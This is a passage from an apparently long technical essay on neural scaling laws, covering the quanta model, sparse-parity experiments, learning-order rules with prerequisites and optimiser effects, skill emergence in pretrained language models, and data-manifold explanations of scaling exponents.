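This is one way an architecture could improve at tasks unrelated to its new abilities. Suppose a fifth of quanta are inexpressible and take ten times as many parameters. The average quantum then takes $2.8c$ parameters. An architecture that can express all of them fits 2.8 times as many quanta into the same number of parameters, most of which the old architecture could also have expressed. With $\alpha = 0.083$, this cuts the reducible loss by about 8%.

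Merrill and colleagues wanted to use this theory to explain a practical result. They had replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, with a type of recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, needed 35% fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3's loss on web text, and 49% fewer to match its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The exam's questions, on subjects such as law and biology, have no obvious connection to tracking cups.

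They also trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, on identical data, and measured each model's loss at five points in training. They fitted the losses with the sum of a floor, a parameter term $A/N^{\alpha_N}$ and a data term $B/D^{\alpha_D}$. The exponents of the two architectures were statistically indistinguishable, as the theory predicts. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. A transformer would therefore need about 1.8 times as much text to match the hybrid's data term. Neither the floor nor the parameter coefficient $A$ differed clearly between the architectures.

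The support for the theory is weaker than it looks. When Merrill and colleagues left the exponents free, the confidence intervals were wide enough that the fits could have missed a real difference. The theory is also adjustable enough to fit several outcomes, and Merrill and colleagues chose their version of it after seeing the fits. They conclude that the best match is a version where inexpressible quanta need more examples but no more parameters, and reduce loss just as much once learned.

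One of Merrill and colleagues' own comparisons is evidence against the theory. A setting called negative eigenvalues lets a recurrent layer reverse a stored value as well as shrink it. Without this setting, the hybrid's accuracy on the longest test of state tracking fell from nearly perfect to 36%, yet recurrent models with and without it scaled almost identically on ordinary text. Running code is the theory's standard example of state tracking, but the hybrid was also slightly worse than Olmo 3 at code after the main phase of pretraining, and became better only after a further phase on selected data. Merrill and colleagues suggest that some other benefit of the recurrent layers, such as more stable training, may explain part of the improvement.

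### A toy task with 500 skills

Researchers can test the theory more directly on a task whose quanta they have designed. Michaud and colleagues used one called multitask sparse parity. Each input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and the right answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

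In a small version with four control bits and eight task bits, an input might be 0100 10110010. The control bits select the second subtask. If that subtask uses positions 1, 4 and 6 of the task bits, which contain 1, 1 and 0, the answer is 0. Control bits of 1000 would select the first subtask, which might use positions 2, 3 and 5 of the same task bits. Those contain 0, 1 and 0, so the answer would be 1. The input doesn't specify which positions each subtask uses, so a network has to learn them from examples.

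A model that reads only two of the three positions can do no better than guessing, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it reverses the answer. The task is thus designed so that partly learning a subtask doesn't help. The experiment can show what follows from this assumption, but it cannot test whether the assumption is true of language.

The full version had 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant positions per subtask. The frequency of the $k$-th subtask was proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained simple networks with a single hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons. In separate runs with a wide network, they varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The smallest set was probably too small to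 include the rarest subtask even once, and the largest was large enough to include it nearly 300 times.

The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped steeply, usually earlier for more frequent subtasks, and these drops added up to a smooth curve. The order was less reliable when network width was the limiting factor, possibly because a network's random starting values influenced which subtasks it learned. Two narrow networks with similar losses could therefore have learned different subtasks, contrary to the strict ordering hypothesis.

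The exponent for training steps did not match the theory, which predicts 0.29, while the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues traced this to the rarer subtasks, which the networks learned faster than expected. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$, but correcting for this raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Much of the remaining gap may arise because the list ends at 500 subtasks, while the formula assumes an infinite list. After a network has learned the first 50 subtasks, about 40% of the remaining uses on an infinite list would come from subtasks beyond rank 500. Without those subtasks, the loss falls toward zero faster than the formula predicts.

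When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of $\alpha$, the exponent for parameters was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. They attributed this to measuring the loss when test loss was lowest, which was before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew with data about as predicted. So even on a task built to satisfy the theory, a measured exponent is not a reliable estimate of $\alpha$, especially when $\alpha$ is small, as it seems to be for language.

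### Why each skill arrives late and then quickly

Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn quanta abruptly and did not derive it from how training works. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied a derivation for the parity task. Their model computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k(x)$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is a ready-made function that gives the correct answer, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, when the input belongs to subtask $k$, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts only the numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$, which stand for the two layers of a network. Their product $R_k = a_k b_k$ is the strength of the skill. It starts at a small value $R_0$ and should end at 1.

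With squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes $a_k$ at a rate proportional to $b_k$, and $b_k$ at a rate proportional to $a_k$. While both are small, both barely move. As either grows, it speeds up the other. If they start equal, the strength of the skill obeys

$$\frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta\, p_k R_k(1-R_k), \qquad R_k(t) = \frac{1}{1+(1/R_0-1)\,e^{-2\eta p_k t}}$$

where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve, with a long delay followed by a rapid rise. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast it with a model that has a single adjustable number per skill in place of the product. There, every skill starts improving at once, and rare skills merely improve more slowly. The delay comes from having two layers that depend on each other, which is essentially the mechanism that Nanda had proposed for circuits in 2022.

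If $R_0$ is one in a million and time is measured in units of $1/(2\eta p_k)$, the skill reaches 5% strength after 10.9 units and 95% after 16.8. Time enters the equation only through the product $p_k t$, so every skill follows the same curve, stretched in proportion to its rarity, and a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach either level. Because $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the rank of the rarest skill learned by time $t$ grows as $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss falls as $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

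The model has the same exponents for parameters and data as the quanta model, and it adds one for computation, defined as parameters multiplied by training time. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train just long enough to learn all $N$ skills that fit. This takes time proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$, so it takes computation proportional to $N^{\alpha+2}$. Since the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, it falls with computation as a power law with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$, or 0.04 if $\alpha$ is 0.083.

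Nam and colleagues also simulated their model with 50,000 skills and $\alpha = 0.1$. The loss fell faster than their formula for training time predicted, because the formula includes skills beyond the 50,000th, which would have added noticeably to the loss. The same effect probably steepened the curve for the 500 parity subtasks, and it is strongest when $\alpha$ is small.

A real network has to discover the functions $g_k$ itself, so Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single parity subtask. They measured how much more slowly it learned than the model, and how many examples (about 800) and hidden neurons (about 4) it needed. From these measurements, they predicted when a network would learn each of five subtasks, with $\alpha = 0.6$. The predictions matched the onset of learning on all five subtasks well, whether the team varied training time, data or width. In a small transformer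 trained on five subtasks, the onset times also grew as $k^{\alpha+1}$, as the theory predicts.

When a subtask had far fewer than 800 examples, the network learned less of it than the theoretical model predicted, and improved more abruptly as data increased. Partly learning a skill helped the network even less than it did in the theory. The network also took longer than the theoretical model to perfect each skill, because several neurons contributed and some of them learned slowly. When width was the limit, results varied widely between runs, because the network sometimes learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

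Much of the model is built in by hand: the skills, their power-law frequencies, the rule that each input uses exactly one skill, and the priority of common skills when capacity is limited. The model also assumes that each skill is learned independently of the others. Nam and colleagues argue that this is a fair approximation for real networks because they learn in stages, finishing one skill before starting the next.

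That justification holds only for the first few skills. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $R_0$ at one in a million, the first three skills each reach 95% before the next reaches 5%, but the fourth is still developing when the fifth begins. When the thousandth skill reaches 5%, about 240 others are between 5% and 95%. A smaller $R_0$ lengthens the delay only logarithmically, so it does not help much. Five subtasks are therefore close to the best case for the approximation, and a language model learning many thousands of skills would have many in progress at once. Those skills might interfere with one another or share parts. The formula for the loss can hold without separate stages, but only if the skills develop independently.

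*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) brings the theory closer to real training. Each task depends on a single direction in the input, and the sum of all the tasks has the form of a two-layer network. The tasks are learned abruptly at different times, and their learning curves again add up to a smooth power law. The result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of ready-made skills, though the tasks are still artificial and separate.

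### Forecasting when a skill will appear

If larger models learn quanta in order of how often they are useful, we should be able to estimate the scale at which a skill will appear from how often it would improve prediction. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting future abilities this way. Suppose models learn one skill at 100 million parameters, and another skill would be useful a hundredth as often. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the second skill's rank is about 70 times higher ($100^{1/1.083}$), so it should appear at about 7 billion parameters. If data were the limit instead, the second skill would require 100 times as much data as the first.

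The abilities people test for often depend on several quanta, and would still appear suddenly if those quanta had similar ranks. Forecasting an ability would therefore require knowing which quanta it depends on, as well as their frequencies.

Nobody has a reliable way to obtain either before a model has the skill. For example, counting the sums in a text would not give the use frequency of addition. The answer to a sum may appear earlier in the same document, where the model can copy it, or the sum may be so common that the model has memorised it. A circuit that adds helps only in the remaining cases. Existing methods identify quanta by examining a trained model, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the results often do not correspond to interpretable skills. It also criticises the quanta model for usually treating skills as independent. Some skills may be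 learnable only after others, in which case frequency alone would wrongly predict when they are learned.

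## Circuits that must be learned after others

If a network needs subtraction to do division, it will not learn division before subtraction, no matter how often division comes up. Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn skills in order of frequency, which leaves out such prerequisites. Later experiments on artificial tasks showed that prerequisites can matter far more than frequency, and Minniti and colleagues have proposed a rule that combines the two.

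### A task that networks learn only through its parts

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds a simple hierarchy to multitask sparse parity. In the new task, compositional multitask sparse parity, several control bits, each of which selects a subtask, can be on at once instead of only one. The answer is the parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) of the bits at all the positions in the selected subtasks. No two subtasks share a position. An example is atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are.

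Their main experiment had four atomic subtasks, each the parity of four of the 64 task bits. When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits used by the subtasks. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 640,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four atomic parities can get the composite answer by taking the parity of those four results.

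The team trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on an equal mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 had learned the composite task, most within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it in two billion examples. If frequency alone determined what a network learns next, this second group should have learned the task sooner, because it made up 100% of their examples rather than 20%.

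Depth also helped. When the networks had one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 learned the composite task from the mixture, and those that did took much longer. This fits the idea that the first layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. This division of work can't be the whole explanation, because even the shallow networks did better on the mixture than networks that saw only composite examples.

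Michaud and colleagues call this task "fairly contrived" and leave open whether real tasks show effects as strong. Parity is an extreme case because knowing most of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. Partial knowledge probably helps with most language skills, so a network could learn them directly.

### Conditional complexity

Minniti and colleagues accounted for prerequisites in a rule for how long a network takes to learn a quantum. In their rule, the time depends on how often the quantum is used and on its conditional complexity, which is how hard the computation is to learn given what the network has already learned.

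Take a quantum $q$ that the network lacks, and let $p_q$ be the share of examples that need it. In each step, gradient descent averages the changes that would reduce the loss on each example, and moves the parameters by that average times the learning rate $\eta$. The examples that need $q$ all push towards building it. The others push in unrelated directions, and the derivation assumes that those pushes cancel out. If each relevant example pushes with average strength $s_q$, one step makes progress of $\eta\,p_q s_q$. If the network has to travel a distance $d_q$ before the quantum works reliably, the number of steps is

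$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q s_q} \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}$$

Here $\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity, which is high if the solution is far from the network's current parameters or if the gradient points only weakly towards it. The network next learns whichever quantum within its reach has the largest $p_q/\kappa_q$. If all quanta had the same conditional complexity, this would reduce to the quanta model's assumption that learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$.

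Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute $x^8$ for every input. The frequency of this computation is 100% from the start, so low frequency can't explain a delay in learning it. But computing $x^8$ directly may be very hard to learn. Squaring is easier, and squaring three times gives $x^8$, so the conditional complexity of $x^8$ drops once the network can square. The network may therefore learn squaring first, even though no example has $x^2$ as its target.

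Since $\kappa_q$ is defined through the network's own progress, anyone who knows the learning time and the frequency can always choose a $\kappa_q$ that makes the rule fit. The rule predicts something only if $\kappa_q$ comes from another source, such as the known structure of an artificial task. It also assumes that the learning rate and the rest of the network's knowledge stay roughly constant while the quantum forms.

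Changing the order in which a network learns quanta need not change the scaling exponent. Suppose conditional complexity varies by at most a fixed factor between quanta and shows no trend with rank. The network then learns some rare quanta early and some common ones late, but the loss still falls with training steps as a power law with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, and only the constant in front changes.

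If the number of examples needed to learn the $k$-th quantum scales as $k^{\delta}$, the exponent for data becomes $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\delta)$. For $\alpha = 0.083$, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the exponent from 0.077 to 0.052. Later quanta could instead be easier to learn, because the network can build them from parts it already has. In that case $\delta$ would be negative, and $\delta = -0.5$ would give an exponent of 0.14. Minniti and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero in their scaling experiments, so the experiments don't show which case describes language.

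### Tests on hierarchical parity

To test the rule, Minniti and colleagues built a task called hierarchical sparse parity, in which skills form trees. Each skill has its own pair of input bits, and a skill at the root of a tree returns the parity of its pair. Every other skill combines the parity of its pair with its parent's answer by NAND, which returns 0 only if both inputs are 1. The order of the steps matters with NAND, whereas chaining parities would produce one larger parity, as in the 2025 task, regardless of order. The network receives the input bits, a label for the skill and the right answer, but no information about the trees.

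They began with a flat version, which had no hierarchy, to isolate the effect of frequency. It contained 64 two-bit parities, the $k$th with frequency proportional to $1/k$. Each task's loss fell sharply at its own time, while the average loss fell over a span 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. The model generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time (1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means they are reversed). In four repeats with new starting values or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, so frequency left much of the timing unexplained even though the tasks were nominally equal in complexity.

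In a hierarchy of 60 skills, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to a skill's frequency, and each additional level in the tree multiplied it by about 1.14. This effect is much milder than in the 2025 experiment, where the composite task could not be learned without its parts. One likely reason is that a network can often get NAND right with only partial knowledge. On a skill one level below the root, a network that always answers 1 is right three quarters of the time.

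Whether a network builds on a parent skill depends on the data. In a two-level hierarchy, Minniti and colleagues varied how often child skills came up in training relative to their parents, while keeping the functions the same. When children came up 1.1 times as often, the networks learned the child before the parent in none of the 96 parent-child pairs (pooled from three training runs). They learned the child first in 7 pairs when children came up twice as often, and in 73 when children came up five times as often. If the child is common enough, the network can learn it directly, without mastering the parent, even when the task defines the child in terms of the parent.

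Composition also changes the shape of an individual loss curve. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks took the NAND of a private input bit and a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. The loss levels can be worked out in advance, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats):

- A network that knows neither input can only learn that the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, for a loss of 0.81 bits.
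- If it knows one input, it is certain of the answer when that input is 0 and has to guess when it is 1, for an average of 0.5 bits.
- If it knows both, the loss is zero.

One task followed this staircase closely. The network learned the private bit by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps until the network learned the shared parity. The shared parity came second because it involved three bits and was much harder to learn. If frequency alone had determined the order, it would have come first, since every example that needs this private bit also needs the shared parity, and so do the examples of seven other tasks.

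This is a small example of a polygenic prediction, and with many more quanta the steps would blend into a gradual curve. The evidence for the staircase is thin because it comes from one highlighted task in one training run. Minniti and colleagues point out that this evidence does not establish that the network internally uses the two parts they defined.

### When the optimiser favours rare skills

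The rule that learning time is proportional to $\kappa_q/p_q$ assumes plain gradient descent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead used Adam to train a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. Under that rule, the rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to improve rapidly on it just as it finished learning the common task. The paper calls this pattern the Domino effect.

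The cause is easy to see in sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the common task's gradient is large, it determines the direction for nearly every parameter, and the network makes no progress on the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes. The rare task's gradient then determines the direction, and the steps are as large as before even if the rare task's gradient is tiny.

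Liu and colleagues describe this as competition for a limited resource. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1 and falling to 0. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $\eta$ is an effective learning rate and $N_0$ stands for effort lost to noise. Each skill gets a share of the training effort in proportion to its current gradient, $p_i u_i$.

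If $N_0$ is zero, summing this equation over all skills gives a total rate of exactly $-\eta$, so the network gains skill at a constant rate, however rare the remaining skills are. The number of quanta learned therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps $S$, whereas in the quanta model it grows only as $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The loss then falls as $S^{-\alpha}$, so training steps have the same exponent as parameters.

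In the strict form of this regime, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, each skill starts only when the previous one is complete. This requires each skill to be far more frequent than the next. Frequencies that follow a power law do not differ that much from one skill to the next, so many skills would again develop at the same time. The total rate would still be constant, because its derivation does not depend on the frequencies.

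Noise eventually ends this faster regime. As the network learns, the sum $\sum_j p_j u_j$ shrinks until it falls below $N_0$. After that, each skill again improves at a rate proportional to its own frequency, and the number learned again grows as $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. In the simulations, $N_0$ rose with the learning rate and with gradient noise, so lowering the learning rate during training, which is common practice, should prolong the faster regime. Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 500 parity subtasks under several settings of Adam. With the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to fall between the predictions of the two models. When $\alpha$ is as small as 0.083, those predictions barely differ (0.083 and 0.077).

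The Domino effect can also occur because one skill depends on others. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it had perfected the other two. It may have reused them, but a four-bit parity also has a weaker gradient at first, so the network might have learned it last anyway. To test this, the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally complex but has nothing in common with the other tasks. The network learned this task much later than it had learned the original one. The difference between the two runs measures conditional complexity fairly directly, because only the usefulness of earlier learning had changed.

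Liu and colleagues then added dependence to the equation by multiplying a skill's learning rate by a factor that stays near zero until its prerequisites are in place. In one simulated chain of three skills, the rarest was a prerequisite for the second, which was a prerequisite for the most frequent. The simulation learned the rarest skill first and the most frequent last. Because they put the dependence in by hand, this result illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. They leave open the much harder problem of inferring dependencies from a real training run.

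### A power law from branching skills

A hierarchy might also explain why use frequencies follow a power law in the first place. The trade-off that Minniti and colleagues propose, in which deeper levels contain more skills but each gets less use, has a simple form if the skills make up a tree. Suppose each skill branches into $\rho$ more specialised ones, and a fraction $f$ of its uses need nothing more specialised. The remaining uses are divided equally among the branches. From one level to the next, the number of skills grows by a factor of $\rho$, while the use of each falls by a factor of $\beta = \rho/(1-f)$. At depth $d$, a typical skill has a rank of about $\rho^d$ and a frequency proportional to $\beta^{-d}$, so frequency falls with rank as a power law with

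$$1+\alpha = \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln\rho}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\ln\rho}$$

The monkey at the typewriter is the special case with $\rho = 26$ and $f = 1/27$. With three branches, $\alpha = 0.083$ requires $f$ to be about 9%. A small $\alpha$ therefore means that most uses of a general skill also require a more specialised one, which seems plausible for language. $\alpha$ must also be positive in this tree, because the branches together can't have more uses than the skill they grow from.

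Besides the fixed relation between growth and decline, the argument assumes that every use follows a single path through the tree. But predicting one word may take grammar, knowledge of the topic and some arithmetic together, and if a use can follow several branches, $\alpha$ is no longer guaranteed to be positive. Skills at the same depth must also have similar frequencies, and missing any one of them must add about the same loss per use.

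Minniti and colleagues used hierarchical sparse parity to test whether such a tree produces a scaling law. They built trees with two branches per skill and chose the frequencies to give three values of $\alpha$. To measure scaling with parameters, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 skills. To measure scaling with data, they tracked one wide network per value of $\alpha$ as it trained on fresh examples of 4,088 skills.

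| α set by the tree | Fitted exponent for parameters (error) | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 (1.4%) | 0.167 | 0.183 (9.9%) |
| 0.25 | 0.259 (3.5%) | 0.200 | 0.253 (26.7%) |
| 0.34 | 0.320 (5.7%) | 0.253 | 0.288 (13.7%) |

The slopes for parameters are close to the predictions, though the points scatter noticeably around the fitted lines and each comes from a single training run. Some networks became unstable late in training, so Minniti and colleagues used earlier snapshots of them. The slopes for data are much less reliable. When the researchers split each fitted range in half, the slope for $\alpha = 0.34$ was 0.43 in the earlier half and 0.12 in the later one. A curve that bends this much is not well described by a single exponent, so the agreement for data depends on where the fit begins and ends.

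Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match would not confirm that the networks built later skills from earlier ones. The trees determined how often each skill came up, so a network that learned every skill separately, in order of frequency, could produce the same slopes.

### The order in real language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026) looked for such an order in real pretraining. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with simple skills coming before the complex skills built from them. The study used 91 short tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 were composite, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both forming the gerund and converting to uppercase.

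The researchers tested about 20 training snapshots of each of nine models on these tasks. The models came from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task counted as having emerged at the first snapshot that reached a fixed accuracy, usually 80%. Copying emerged early in every model. Changing the case of letters came next, then plurals and gerunds, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged .81 and was never below .64. (The average covers 45 pairs, which implies ten models, and the results table does include a tenth.) This agreement is striking because the models' training data differed a great deal. One LLM360 model, for instance, learned from a mixture heavy in code.

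In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. The predicted order failed in the other 29%, with the composite emerging before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. Those 3 cases all involved giving a first letter. In the study's printed example, the simple version of that task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions use single words, so the supposed part may have been harder than the composite.

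The successes also need some caution, because "no earlier" includes ties, which are likely with so few snapshots. A composite task is also harder to get right than its parts, whatever the order of learning. If a model forms 85% of gerunds correctly and capitalises 85% of words correctly, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The composite task would then reach the 80% mark later even if the model had begun to learn all three tasks at the same time. The study defined the prerequisites by how it constructed the tasks, and does not claim that the models compute the composites from those parts.

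The agreement between models depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the average correlation was .86. It fell to .53 when the researchers instead recorded when each model reached half of its own best score on a task, and to .50 when they used 80% of the best score. They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score early on without having learned the task. They suggest that a fixed threshold captures when a circuit for the task begins to work.

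A less favourable reading is possible because a fixed mark ranks tasks partly by difficulty, and the same tasks may be hard for different models even if the models learn them in different orders. Also, if every model went from failing a task to mastering it in one jump, both kinds of mark would fall within that jump and give nearly the same order. The two kinds of mark gave very different results, which suggests that much of the learning was gradual or incomplete.

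The models' internal activity gave some independent support for shared structure. For each task, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, closely enough to predict the curve of a held-out composite task. Predicting from only the simple tasks increased the typical error by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps the ability to chain operations, which would itself be a prerequisite for learning them.

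### Training steps and model size

A theory in which larger models add circuits needs to give the order in which circuits are learned during training and the order in which they are added as models grow. In the quanta model these orders are the same, because use frequency determines both. Conditional complexity makes them differ, because a network short of training time does best on quanta with a high $p_q/\kappa_q$, while a network short of parameters does best on quanta with a high $p_q/c_q$, where $c_q$ is the number of parameters the quantum takes up.

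A circuit can be hard to learn without needing many parameters, and the reverse is also possible. A 16-bit parity is extremely hard for gradient descent to find, but a few dozen neurons can compute it, so extra training or better examples would help far more than extra width. Each fact in a long list of unrelated facts may be easy to learn, but storing them all takes many parameters.

In the study, the orders in which the Pythia models with 410 million and 12 billion parameters learn tasks have a correlation of .79, so the small model seems to learn them in much the same order as the large one. If small models merely stopped earlier in that order, ranking tasks by the smallest model that learns them would give the same order. Testing this would require training models of many sizes on the same data and recording the smallest one that learns each task. The study's largest family has only four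 sizes, so it can sort the 91 tasks into at most five groups.

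## The case for gradual refinement of an approximation

A larger model could have a lower loss without learning to do anything that a smaller one cannot. Both might approximate the same function, from the preceding text to the probabilities of the next token, with the larger one doing so more accurately. On this view, the power law describes how quickly the approximation improves as the number of parameters grows.

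### Dividing up a data manifold

Suppose a camera photographs a vase while a lamp moves around the room. Each photograph has millions of pixels, but three numbers specify the lamp's position, so the photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension, $d$. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold that preserves only what matters for the task. The network then approximates the right answer as a function of position on that manifold.

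The scaling exponent follows from three steps:

1. Divide a $d$-dimensional cube of side 1 into $N$ equal cells of width $s$. Since $N s^d = 1$, the width is $s = N^{-1/d}$.
2. Fit a linear function in each cell. It can match the true function's value and slope there, so the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to $s^2$.
3. The squared error is then proportional to $s^4$, or $N^{-4/d}$, so $\alpha_N = 4/d$.

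Cross-entropy loss has the same exponent because, when the predicted probabilities are nearly right, the loss above the floor is proportional to the square of their error. The argument suits networks of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged) because these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. A network with $N$ parameters can have far more than $N$ pieces but cannot adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take $N$ as its effective number of cells.

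In four dimensions, doubling the parameters would halve the reducible loss. The exponent of 0.076 for language implies a much larger $d$, about 53 ($4/0.076$). Increasing the parameters tenfold then makes each cell only 4% narrower and lowers the loss by 16%. Even a 100,000-fold increase narrows the cells by only about a fifth. This is how Sharma and Kaplan explain why the power law holds over such a long range, since a smooth function is unlikely to look very different through slightly narrower cells.

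*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to data. With $D$ training examples on the manifold, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. If the network interpolates smoothly between examples, $\alpha_D$ is also $4/d$.

Neither argument needs a hypothesis about how often skills are useful. The quanta model produces a power law because it assumes that these frequencies already follow one. In both arguments here, the power law comes from geometry, and a small exponent just means that the data vary in many ways.

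### How well the dimensions match

The theory would be circular if $d$ could only be computed from the exponent, so Sharma and Kaplan measured it separately, using the activations in a network's last hidden layer. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, this ratio is at least 2 for a fraction $2^{-d}$ of points, which is a quarter of them when $d = 2$ and about one in a thousand when $d = 10$. The distribution of the ratios therefore gives an estimate of $d$.

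In experiments on artificial data, a "teacher" network with random weights computed answers from between 2 and 19 input numbers, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. The value of $4/\alpha_N$ was close to the measured dimension throughout. The theory also predicts that if the loss is the $p$-th power of the error instead of the square, the exponent should be $2p/d$, and the students of a teacher with about seven dimensions followed this rule. A simple image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, agreed with the theory too, but the power laws were less clear on three other image datasets. When Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of data, they found good agreement for students of artificial teachers and a much looser relationship for real images.

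Agreement is worst for language. In the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90, but the exponent implies 53. Their method usually underestimates dimensions above about 20, so the true gap may be larger. Allowing for a loss floor widens the gap further. The illustrative floor of 1 nat used earlier gives an exponent of 0.11 to 0.12, which implies only 33 to 36 dimensions, and the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2022 implies about 12.

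This result is consistent with Sharma and Kaplan's theory because $4/d$ is only a lower bound on the exponent. The exponent equals $4/d$ for a function with no special structure, but a network can learn a simpler function faster. They demonstrated this by training students on the summed outputs of two or three separate teachers with three inputs each. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the teachers' dimensions, but the exponent stayed close to the value for a single teacher because the students could approximate each teacher separately.

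If text has a structure like this, GPT-2's high dimension no longer contradicts the original theory. But the total dimension no longer predicts the exponent, and a network that handles many parts of its task separately seems much more modular than the one the theory describes. A single dimension also may not describe text well, since the measured dimension within one passage of 1,024 tokens was only about 7.

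Later researchers have sometimes used the theory to infer a manifold's dimension from a fitted exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a study of chemistry models, fitted a data exponent of about 0.54 and inferred a low-dimensional manifold from it (about 7 dimensions, if $\alpha_D = 4/d$). This inference assumes the theory, so it gives the theory no extra support.

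Better evidence for refinement comes from an experiment in which Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones. The loss changed, but the data exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the images had a strong effect on the exponent. Both results are expected if the network mainly models the geometry of its inputs. A list of task-specific skills should presumably change when the task does, although a defender of quanta could reply that recognising fur or wheels is useful under either set of categories.

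### Kernels and their eigenmodes

A more mathematical version of the refinement theory uses kernels. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input by combining its similarities to the training examples. An extremely wide network with suitable starting values learns in the same way as kernel regression with a particular fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, so mathematicians can calculate the network's learning curve.

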